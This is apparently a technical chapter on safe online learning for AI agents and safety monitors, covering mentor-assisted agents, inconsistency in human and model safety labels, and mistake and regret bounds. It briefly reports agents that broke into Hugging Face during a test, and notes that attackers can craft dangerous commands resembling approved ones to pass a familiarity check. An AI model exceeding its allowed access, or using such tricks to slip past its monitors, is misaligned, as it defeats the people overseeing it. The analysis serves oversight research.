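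The agent can reduce its questions only if an answer in one situation says something about others. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call the assumption they need local generalisation. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Copying the mentor's action from a similar situation changes the chance of safety by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If $L=1$ and the distance is 0.01, copying adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

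### Why rare questions are not enough in general

Even with local generalisation, an agent that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 30,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions has no risk. The other action has a small risk, which peaks in the middle of the section at the highest level local generalisation allows.

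An answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has no answer for at least 29,000 sections and has to guess there. Half its guesses are wrong, and with $L=1$ each wrong guess has an average chance of one in 120,000 of causing a catastrophe. The agent has about a 2% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, while the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

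The proof uses far more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than rounds. With too many sections, each wrong guess would carry too little risk to matter. As the number of rounds grows, the regret of any agent that asks questions in a share of rounds approaching zero can approach 1, the highest possible value. Knowing $L$ and all the situations in advance does not help the agent.

### How the agent becomes safe and independent

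The construction relies on a class of policies that can combine the sections in every possible way. If the mentor's policy comes from a class with finite Littlestone dimension, the agent can avoid catastrophe without constantly asking for help. Finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are smoothed, meaning that no adversary can concentrate them too much.

The agent runs an ordinary online learner that predicts the mentor's action, and asks for help in two cases. It asks at random in a small share of rounds, which gives the learner its training labels and limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy. It also asks whenever the situation isn't close to any stored example in which the mentor took the action the learner now proposes. This limits how dangerous each departure can be.

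Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, simplify the proof and allow any suitable online learner. As with random review, a mistake bound of $d$ becomes $dT/q$ on average if the learner receives about $q$ random labels over $T$ rounds. If the agent asks about anything farther than $\delta$ from a matching example, each mistake adds at most $L\delta$ to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most

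$$L\,\delta\cdot\frac{dT}{q}.$$

The familiarity check can't lead to too many questions either. If the mentor confirms the proposed action, the answer covers that action in all situations within $\delta$ of the current one, and a bounded space has room for only a limited number of such answers. If the mentor chooses a different action, the learner has made a mistake, and the number of mistakes is already limited.

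For situations described by $n$ features, the paper sets $q = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\delta = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The table uses these formulas with $n=1$, $d=10$ and $L=1$. It omits questions about unfamiliar situations, which are fewer than the random questions.

| Rounds | Share of random questions | Familiar distance | Departures from the mentor | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
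| 10,000 | 10% | 0.01 | 100 | no useful limit |
| 100 million | 1% | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 1% |

The agent departs from the mentor's policy more often in longer runs, but each departure becomes so much safer that the total risk falls. It falls slowly even with one feature. With ten features, the same formula puts the added risk at 10% only after about $10^{44}$ rounds. These are upper bounds, so an agent might do far better in practice.

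Computation is another obstacle. The algorithm in the 2024 paper keeps a weight for every policy in a finite set that stands in for the whole class. For a Littlestone dimension of 10 and 100 million rounds, the paper's bound on the size of that set is about $10^{74}$.

### Actions that change what comes next

The product of risks covers catastrophe but ignores how well the agent does its job. It also compares the agent and the mentor on the same situations, although an agent's actions usually affect which situations arise later. An agent that deleted the customer records could still score well if it then did everything possible without them.

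The 2025 paper instead lets the agent and the mentor start from the same state and follow their own paths, with no resets. Without help, no agent can guarantee a good result, because one untried action may lead to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which. Earlier work usually assumed that every error was recoverable or gave the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster. Two papers from 2019 used a mentor, but they covered only a finite number of states, and their regret bounds grew in proportion to that number.

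Plaut and colleagues show that the agent described above also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm. An agent can earn less than the mentor by choosing worse actions or by ending up in worse states. The agent never observes its risks, so it behaves the same whatever they are, and the guarantee holds for every risk function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof uses a risk function that captures how actions affect later states, so an agent that avoids "catastrophe" under this function also avoids ending up in states that the mentor would have avoided.

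As the number of steps grows, the average loss per step relative to the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the learner asks for help. This is weaker than the result for catastrophe alone, where the total added risk approaches zero. Here the total loss of reward may keep growing, though more slowly than the number of steps.

### Is the mentor safe enough?

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor's policy would probably cause a catastrophe, an agent that matches it has low regret and is just as dangerous. For a 90% chance of making 100 million decisions without a catastrophe, the mentor's average risk per decision has to be about one in a billion. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

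People who supervise AI agents don't always meet that standard. In June 2026, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, but the staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. An agent that asked those people for help might have received the wrong answer.

The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. If the agent takes a million actions a day and asks about 1% of them, the mentor must answer 10,000 questions a day. The theorem assumes that the mentor answers the last question as carefully as the first and never changes its policy.

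### Does similarity track danger?

The agent only needs to measure how far a new situation is from the nearest relevant example. It doesn't need to know $L$ or have a full description of what makes two situations alike. Plaut and colleagues suggest using an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates how much an item differs from past data. But nobody can calculate the actual risk from the formula without knowing $L$.

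An example from Plaut and colleagues shows how the similarity measure can fail. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size would still treat the two as nearly identical, and the agent would reuse the smaller spot's answer for the larger one without asking for help. Plaut and colleagues correctly reply that a better measure would place the two spots far apart, but whoever builds it would have to know where the risk jumps, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

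Computer commands can have the same problem. A command that deletes a folder called "backup-old" differs by only four characters from one that deletes "backup". A detector that compares text may classify the second command as familiar, and an attacker can search for dangerous actions that look like approved ones. Goel and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to tell from a single item whether it is an outlier, so their learner measures disagreement among the surviving rules instead.

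Some assumption about similarity is unavoidable for many classes. Suppose a million random items arrive and one in 200,000 falls in a hidden unsafe band, so about five are unsafe. An agent that asks about 1% of items at random and acts as if the rest were safe has about a 99% chance of taking at least one unsafe action. Local generalisation excludes this case if each unsafe action is catastrophic, because it assumes that a band that narrow can be only slightly dangerous.

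## How consistent are the safety labels that people and models give?

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that one rule agrees with every label, whether the labels come from reviewers, users or a mentor. If a reviewer calls an item safe on Monday and unsafe on Thursday, no rule that reads only the item can fit both labels, however large the hypothesis class. Labels on different items can also conflict when the class is small. For example, no cut-off fits both the unsafe item at 610 and the safe one at 640.

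### The same labeller on different days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time on average. They changed their answers least when nearly all the features favored the same patient. All had passed the attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the changes.

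In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate was 74% when they had first called the response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but because of this result the researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

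People's harm ratings can depend on wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. Across 281 cases in which the same person scored both prompts in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. With only three pairs, these rates may depend heavily on the particular prompts.

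Some labellers are far more consistent. The main annotator for *ToxiFrench* (2025) relabelled 500 French comments as toxic or not, and 97–98% of the labels matched. The same person marked nearly 10% of the comments "maybe", so labellers can be consistent even when they are sometimes unsure.

Language models now supply many labels, and they contradict themselves too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly judged the same 29 pairs of answers, and their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average. Each model gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the pairs, but flipped about half the time on its worst pair. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat responses, the most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

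These models pick their words partly at random, and developers can turn most of that randomness off. Even then, *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes on a rerun, though one of the other models changed none. Developers could store each verdict and reuse it whenever the identical item returns. That removes the visible contradiction, but it makes the first answer permanent, and a reworded copy of the item may still get the opposite label.

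### Different labellers, different rules

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to measure disagreement about safety. They had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They then removed 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104 ratings of every conversation. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar faults.

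A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. A monitor that reproduced the majority label perfectly would therefore miss about 105 violations and raise 14 false alarms, judged by the expert labels. With 104 votes per conversation, one rater's careless mistakes can hardly affect the majority, so such mistakes don't explain this gap.

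Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the causes of disagreement by fitting a simple rule to each rater's labels and comparing it with a rule fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had misread the task and called a conversation unsafe because the user was abusive, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others called replies unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these replies safe, but the written policy doesn't settle whether they are. A third cause is that people hold different values, and no instruction can resolve that without favoring some values over others.

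Raters' backgrounds explain some of their disagreement, but probably not most of it. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, by 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A randomly chosen woman gives a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with probability 0.55, and a Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Black raters aged 18 to 27 were the most cohesive group, yet agreement among them was only 1.39 times their agreement with everyone else. Giving each group its own rule would still leave a lot of disagreement within the groups.

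People disagree more often about the items in these two datasets than about ordinary traffic, because the DICES conversations were deliberately provocative and Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that trained raters had already disagreed about.

Different models also apply different rules. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and pairs of models disagreed on 10–20% of the items. Models still disagree when they are given a detailed written policy. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, and pairs of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the verdicts. The researchers examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification's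 principles rather than to oversights.

Some judges are stricter than others. In *BMMS* (2026), the study's main judge found that GPT-4o broke a hard constraint in its own specification on 14 of 40 test prompts (35.0%), while a Google model found violations on 9 (22.5%) and an OpenAI model on 17 (42.5%). The last two judges must therefore have disagreed on at least eight prompts. Swapping the judge barely changed the ranking of the models under test. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but an online learner updates on individual labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that the subject matters too, with models recognising explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe financial advice.

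Even one labeller's answers may not fit a simple rule. The rules that Oesterling and colleagues fitted include a kind that flags a text if it contains any of certain combinations of 483 concepts. This kind is close to the warning-sign rules that Winnow learns. On new items about drugs and weapons, these rules matched the five models' labels 71–83% of the time and the dataset's original human labels 91% of the time. A better rule of this kind may exist, and some of the errors may come from the software that detected the concepts. Still, these results give little support for assuming that such a rule fits every label.

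### Criteria that change

A careful labeller may change the rule on purpose. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool that helps people write criteria for grading a language model's outputs. They observed what they call criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but also work out their criteria by grading. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs a person had seen, so nobody could have written them down at the start. A person's first and hundredth labels may therefore follow different rules, and each may be correct under the rule the person was using at the time.

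Keswani and colleagues measured a similar change by fitting a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which might be a considered change of mind or a shortcut. Others varied without any clear direction. The researchers point out that an AI system should follow the shift to fewer features if it reflects better judgement and ignore changes caused by fatigue, but the answers alone don't show why a participant changed.

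Teams sometimes revise their labelling instructions partway through a project. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators marked political arguments that leave a premise unstated. The researchers kept changing the guidelines between batches, first requiring annotators to break each text into its propositions and later narrowing what counted as controversial, so the labels in the early batches follow an older version of the guidelines.

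When a company revises its safety policy, its old labels may no longer match it. Suppose the company decides that a chatbot must refuse a harmful request outright and may not just change the subject. Every "safe" label on a reply that only changed the subject now contradicts the policy, although the reviewers made no mistake. The company can relabel its stored examples, but the learner has already updated on the old labels.

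### Facts the learner cannot see

Reviewers often have information that the learner doesn't. For example, when one coworker sends another a client's insurance details, a reviewer can look up whether the recipient handles that client's claims, but the monitor may see only the text. If 30% of such messages go to people who don't need the details, any rule that uses only the text will be wrong on at least 30% of them. Even perfectly consistent reviewers can therefore give labels that look contradictory when only the text is available.

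Annotators can lack context too. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators had to label sentences that told someone to go back to a certain region. Such a sentence can be an insult or ordinary advice, depending on the conversation. The annotators agreed to label ambiguous cases as not harmful, which makes the labels consistent but also labels some real insults as not harmful.

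*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the learner's data. This includes who the labeller was and which instructions they followed, as well as missing facts about the item, so most of the disagreement and drift described above also comes from hidden context. If the data included the labeller's name and the version of the policy, a single rule might fit the labels.

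The paper proves that when preferences depend on hidden context, ordinary reward-model training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by how often it beats the others on average. This ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 55% of judges rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 55% of judges, so its average is 55%. B beats A with 45% and C with 100%, so its average is 72.5%. A reward model trained equally on all three comparisons therefore scores B above A, although most judges prefer A.

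Supplying the missing facts helps only if the learner has also learned how people use them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave existing reward models the personal details that a chatbot remembered about each user. These models predicted the user's strong preferences 59% of the time. A new model trained on people's choices among responses that used their own details reached 73%.

### Comparisons that run in a circle

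Judges may prefer output A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model can't fit all three labels because it gives each output a single score, and the scores would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. A learner that memorised a separate verdict for every pair could fit them all, since each label concerns a different pair.

A majority vote can produce a circle even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three outputs A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If three judges ranked three outputs at random, a majority vote would produce a circle 1 time in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under random rankings the probability of a circle approaches 1 exponentially fast as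 the number of outputs grows. Real judges share many preferences, so the random case overstates the risk.

A single language model can behave like such a committee. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains circular preferences in a model's answers by proposing that the model follows different orderings on different occasions, each free of circles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were circular more often when the systems it compared were close in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo.

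Circles seem to be a smaller problem than contradictory labels on the same item. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), about 2% of triples in one set of GPT-4o's labels broke the ordering requirement. If 10,000 comparisons formed separate triples and 2% of the triples were circles, any reward function would contradict at least 67 labels. Developers can avoid circles by having the judge score each output separately, because numbers can always be ranked, but the scores may still change from one run to the next.

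### From agreement to contradictory labels

Most studies report how often two labellers agree, whereas online learning theory needs the number of labels that a rule must contradict. Suppose there is one true rule, and two labellers each depart from it independently on a share $q$ of items. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = (1-q)^2 + q^2 = 1 - 2q + 2q^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

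An agreement rate of 75% implies that $q$ is about 14.6%, or 1,464 wrong labels in 10,000. Even a monitor that used the true rule from the start would be marked wrong that many times.

Part of this figure doesn't depend on assuming that labellers err independently or that a true rule exists. If two people label each of 5,000 items and disagree on 25% of them, 1,250 items get one label of each kind. Any rule contradicts one label on each of those items, so it contradicts at least 1,250 of the 10,000 labels. The other 214 are an estimate of the labels on items where both labellers made the same mistake.

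That second part is probably too low, because labellers tend to make mistakes on the same items. If half the items are so easy that nobody errs and the other half so hard that everyone guesses, agreement is again 75%, but 2,500 of 10,000 labels are wrong.

Models are especially likely to share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which made its nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer, so choosing more accurate judges may not make them more independent.

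If the errors have correlation $\phi$, the agreement rate becomes $1 - 2q(1-q)(1-\phi)$. The table lists the solutions for $q$, expressed per 10,000 labels.

| Agreement | Labels that any rule must contradict | Wrong labels if errors are independent | Wrong labels at correlation 0.21 | Wrong labels at correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 250 | 257 | 327 | 428 |
| 90% | 500 | 528 | 679 | 901 |
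| 80% | 1,000 | 1,127 | 1,487 | 2,066 |
| 75% | 1,250 | 1,464 | 1,971 | 2,877 |

If every labeller overlooks the same kind of fraud, their labels on it are consistent, and a monitor can fit them without any recorded mistakes. The monitor then keeps letting that fraud through. Having few contradictory labels lowers the mistake bound, but it doesn't show that the rule behind the labels is right.

The calculation also applies to one person's choices on two occasions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that participants repeated 74% of their strong preferences, which implies a slip rate of about 15% if slips are independent. A reward model that knew everyone's settled preferences exactly would match about 85% of their recorded choices.

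### How far can clearer guidelines, adjudication and votes restore one rule?

Developers can reasonably reply that these figures describe raw labels, which nobody has to train on. The evidence on whether better labeling procedures help is encouraging, though much of it comes from fields other than safety.

Clearer instructions greatly improve agreement when people start out confused. In the project on political arguments, agreement among three annotators rose from 0.02 to 0.45 over three batches of guideline revisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026), two graduate students labelled medical abstracts in batches of 200. A third person settled their disagreements and sent them the corrected labels before the next batch. The students' agreement rose from 61% to 86%. When two labels disagree,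 any rule must contradict at least one of them, so it would contradict at least 19.5% of the students' labels at the first rate and 7% at the second.

Narrow questions also make labels more consistent. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 decided whether a model's reasoning deserved the lowest possible score on each of seven dimensions. They agreed on 99.1% of 72,587 points. Such high agreement can overstate the judges' consistency if failures are rare, because two judges who each flagged a random 0.5% of points would agree 99.0% of the time. When the two models evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.6's own reasoning, they disagreed on at least one dimension in 29% of cases.

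Adjudication gives each item a single label, which removes direct contradictions from the training set. The experts in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) agreed directly on 65% of 500 questions about patients' records. An adjudicator settled another 29%, and the researchers excluded the remaining 6%. A monitor in use can't exclude items, because it has to pass or flag even the hardest ones. Even with one label per item, a simple rule may not fit all the labels, for example if the adjudicator decides two similar cases differently.

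A majority vote removes most errors when labellers err independently. If each labeller is wrong on 14.6% of items, the majority of three is wrong on 581 items in 10,000, and the majority of nine is wrong on only 51. Voting helps less when labellers share errors. Independent errors would have made all nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* wrong together on fewer than one of 1,000 items, but they were wrong together on 51, so even a unanimous vote would have been wrong on about 5% of the items.

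The majority label can also depend on which raters are included. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Inconsistent raters gave lower harm scores on average, so their errors pushed the verdict towards "safe" instead of cancelling out. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had rules for flagging items that the overall majority called safe. They suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that the system flags whatever any group considers harmful. This would produce a single rule, but it would flag more items, and no group had chosen the whole rule.

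Disagreement may also be confined to borderline items. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point scale from safe to completely harmful. Across 945 pairs of annotators on 225 prompts, those who disagreed were usually one step apart. The paper cites this as support for merging the four grades into two labels, safe and harmful. The merged labels are more consistent, except where two neighbouring grades fall on opposite sides of the line between safe and harmful.

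Two reviewers with cut-offs at 480 and 520 on the severity score disagree only about items scoring from 480 to 519. If all 1,023 scores are equally common, they agree on 96% of items, and a developer might reasonably treat the disagreements as noise. But an attacker who knows roughly where the cut-offs are can send only items in that range, so that the reviewers disagree on every one.

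## What is still guaranteed when no rule fits all the labels?

The halving algorithm discards a rule the first time a label contradicts it, so a single wrong label can permanently remove the true rule. Suppose a monitor has three candidate cut-offs on the severity score, 300, 500 and 700, and the true one is 500. A reviewer wrongly labels the first item safe, and every later label is correct. The table compares halving with weighted majority, which lowers a rule's weight when a label contradicts it instead of discarding the rule.

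| Round | Score | Label | Halving | Rules left | Weighted majority | Weights of 300, 500 and 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 | safe (wrong) | flag | 700 | flag | ½, ½, 1 |
| 2 | 540 | unsafe | pass | none | pass | ½, ½, ½ |
| 3 | 420 | safe | no rule to use | none | pass | ½, ½, ½ |
| 4 | 540 | unsafe | no rule to use | none | flag | ½, ½, ½ |
| 5 | 610 | unsafe | no rule to use | none | flag | ½, ½, ½ |

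In round 1, halving correctly flags the item, but the wrong label marks it as safe, so halving discards the cut-offs at 300 and 500. In round 2, the remaining cut-off at 700 misses a violation, and the correct label eliminates that rule too. As Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) point out in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, halving then has no rules left to predict with.

A monitor that keeps its last rule can get stuck at 700 and pass every item that scores from 500 to 699, however many arrive. Developers could instead bring back all the rules whenever none is left. With 1,024 cut-offs, halving makes at most 11 mistakes before it runs out of rules. Each time it runs out, every rule, including the best one, has contradicted at least one label since the last restart. If the best rule contradicts $m$ labels in total, the monitor therefore restarts at most $m$ times and makes at most $11m + 10$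 mistakes, which is 230 for $m = 20$.

### Lowering a rule's weight instead of discarding it

Weighted majority starts every rule with a weight of 1. It flags an item if the rules that flag it have a larger total weight than the rules that pass it, and passes the item if the reverse is true. After a mistake, it multiplies the weight of every rule that gave the wrong answer by a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Halving is the special case $\beta = 0$.

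The table uses $\beta = \tfrac12$. Round 2 is a tie, which the learner happens to break by passing the item. After that mistake all three weights are equal again, so the wrong label has no further effect. With equal weights, the majority verdict always matches that of the cut-off at 500, and the monitor makes no more mistakes as long as the labels are correct.

The mistake bound follows from comparing the total weight with the weight of the best rule:

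1. The total weight of $N$ rules starts at $N$.
2. When the learner makes a mistake, the rules that gave the wrong answer hold at least half the weight. They lose half of it, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After $M$ mistakes it is at most $N(3/4)^M$.
3. The best rule contradicts $m$ labels, so its weight is at least $2^{-m}$.

The best rule's weight can't exceed the total, which gives

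$$2^{-m} \le N\left(\tfrac34\right)^M, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M \le \frac{m + \log_2 N}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

With 1,024 cut-offs and $m = 20$, the monitor makes at most 72 mistakes, compared with 230 for halving with restarts. If some rule fits every label, the monitor's bound is 24, compared with 10 for halving. The monitor's bound is higher in that case because its method also has to be able to recover from a wrong label.

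Littlestone and Warmuth show that if $k$ rules each contradict at most $m$ labels, $N/k$ can replace $N$ in the formula, which lowers the bound. This often helps on the severity score, because neighbouring cut-offs differ on only one level. If 32 cut-offs contradict at most 20 labels each, the bound falls from 72 to 60.

### What predictable learners lose

A value of $\beta$ closer to 1 can bring the factor of 2.41 on $m$ down almost to 2, but no deterministic learner can get it below 2. The 1,024 cut-offs include a rule that flags everything and a rule that passes everything. If an adversary presents 41 items and gives each one the label opposite to the learner's prediction, the learner is wrong 41 times. Each label contradicts exactly one of these two rules, so one of them contradicts at most 20 labels.

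In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009) credit Cover with observing in 1965 that two rules are enough to cause this problem. They avoid it by letting the learner make random choices and requiring that the label not depend on how those choices turn out. For a monitor, reviewers should therefore label an item without seeing whether the monitor flagged it. A reviewer who tends to either overrule or agree with the monitor would break this condition.

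The randomised version of weighted majority flags an item with probability equal to the share of the weight on rules that flag it, and updates the weights after every label. If the rules that give the wrong answer hold a share $p_t$ of the weight in round $t$, the learner errs with probability $p_t$, and the update multiplies the total weight by $1-(1-\beta)p_t$, which is at most $e^{-(1-\beta)p_t}$. Let $E$ be the expected number of mistakes, which is the sum of all the $p_t$. Comparing the total weight with that of the best rule now gives

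$$\beta^m \le N e^{-(1-\beta)E}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad E \le \frac{m\ln(1/\beta) + \ln N}{1-\beta}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches 1, the factor on $m$ approaches 1 instead of 2. The table applies both formulas to 1,024 cut-offs. Its last row uses 1,464 wrong labels, the number expected among 10,000 labels if labellers agree on 75% of items and err independently.

| Labels the best rule contradicts | Deterministic, $\beta = 0.5$ | Deterministic, $\beta = 0.9$ | Randomised, $\beta = 0.5$ | Randomised, $\beta = 0.9$ |
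|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 135 | 14 | 69 |
| 20 | 72 | 176 | 42 | 90 |
| 1,464 | 3,551 | 3,142 | 2,043 | 1,612 |

A high $\beta$ makes the learner slow to trust any label, which wastes mistakes when the labels are clean but pays off when many are wrong. If the developers know roughly how large $m$ will be, they can choose $\beta$ to suit it. Ben-David and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes is then at most

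$$m + \sqrt{2m\ln N} + \ln N.$$

If $m$ is unknown, the learner can start with a low guess and restart with a larger one whenever the best rule makes more mistakes than guessed. This adds a modest number of mistakes to the bound.

Filmus and colleagues work out the best possible results. With two opposite rules, of which the better contradicts at most $m$ labels, the lowest expected number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee is exactly

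$$m + \frac{m+\tfrac12}{4^m}\binom{2m}{m}.$$

For $m = 20$ this is 22.6, while a deterministic learner can be forced to make 41 mistakes. For any class of Littlestone dimension $d$, the best expected number of mistakes is $m$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{md} + d$. For a deterministic learner, the best bound is $2m$ plus a term of at most that order.

### Classes with too many rules to weigh

Weighted majority needs a finite list of rules, but some infinite classes have a finite Littlestone dimension. Ben-David and colleagues replace the rules with a finite set of simulated learners, called experts, each running its own copy of Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm.

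The Standard Optimal Algorithm would make at most $d$ mistakes on a sequence of $T$ items if any one rule in the class supplied the labels. A list of the rounds with mistakes is enough to reconstruct those labels, because each label is the opposite of the algorithm's prediction in the listed rounds and matches it in all others. The learner therefore creates one expert for every possible list of at most $d$ rounds. Each expert runs its own copy of the algorithm, reverses the copy's prediction in the listed rounds, and gives the copy the resulting answers as labels.

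For example, suppose the items score 512, 768 and 640, and the rule is a cut-off at 700. The remaining cut-offs tie on all three items. A copy that flags on ties is wrong only on the first and third, so the expert with the list "1, 3" gives the same verdicts as the cut-off at 700.

Some expert matches the best rule exactly, so the learner can run randomised weighted majority on the experts. For $d = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$ items, there are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ experts, far too many to run in practice. But the regret bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm. With $N$ experts, the regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12 T\ln N}$, which is about 620 here. For the severity score, the learner can instead use the 1,024 cut-offs as the experts, which reduces the bound to 186.

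*Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, 2023) uses different experts to cover monitors that choose among any number of verdicts, such as categories of harm. Each expert receives the real labels but updates its copy of the algorithm in at most $d$ chosen rounds. One expert updates only when its copy errs on a label that the best rule fits. This happens at most $d$ times, so the expert makes at most $d$ more mistakes than the best rule, even if it is wrong on every label that the best rule gets wrong.

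No learner can avoid all regret. For the severity score, an adversary can present ten items from a path down the mistake tree, 1,000 times each, and toss a coin for every label. Any learner then makes 5,000 mistakes on average. After each item's 1,000 labels, the adversary follows the branch for the more common label, so some cut-off matches that label on all ten items. Ben-David and colleagues' lower bound of $\sqrt{dT/8}$ shows that the best cut-off makes at least 112 fewer mistakes than the learner on average. The best possible regret over 10,000 items is therefore between 112 and 186, even though the best cut-off may contradict nearly 4,900 labels.

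For general classes, the 2009 bounds left a gap of a logarithmic factor. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) closed it by proving that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$. The proof also applies to reviewing a random sample of traffic when an attacker chooses each item after finding out which earlier ones were sampled. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a large enough sample still shows, to within a chosen error, how often each rule would flag the attacker's items. The required sample size doesn't depend on how many items the attacker sends.

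### When contradictory labels dominate the count

For $d = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 316, ignoring constant factors. If the true rule contradicts 1,464 labels, a learner with regret of at most 316 against that rule makes at most 1,780 recorded mistakes, and fewer than a fifth of them are due to having to learn the rule.

The imbalance grows with the length of the run. Over a million items, $\sqrt{dT}$ is 3,162, while the true rule contradicts about 146,000 labels. The learner's regret per item falls from 3.2% to 0.3%, but the contradictory labels still add 14.6%. A better algorithm can't reduce that 14.6%, so developers would need more consistent labels or a class with a rule that fits the labels better.

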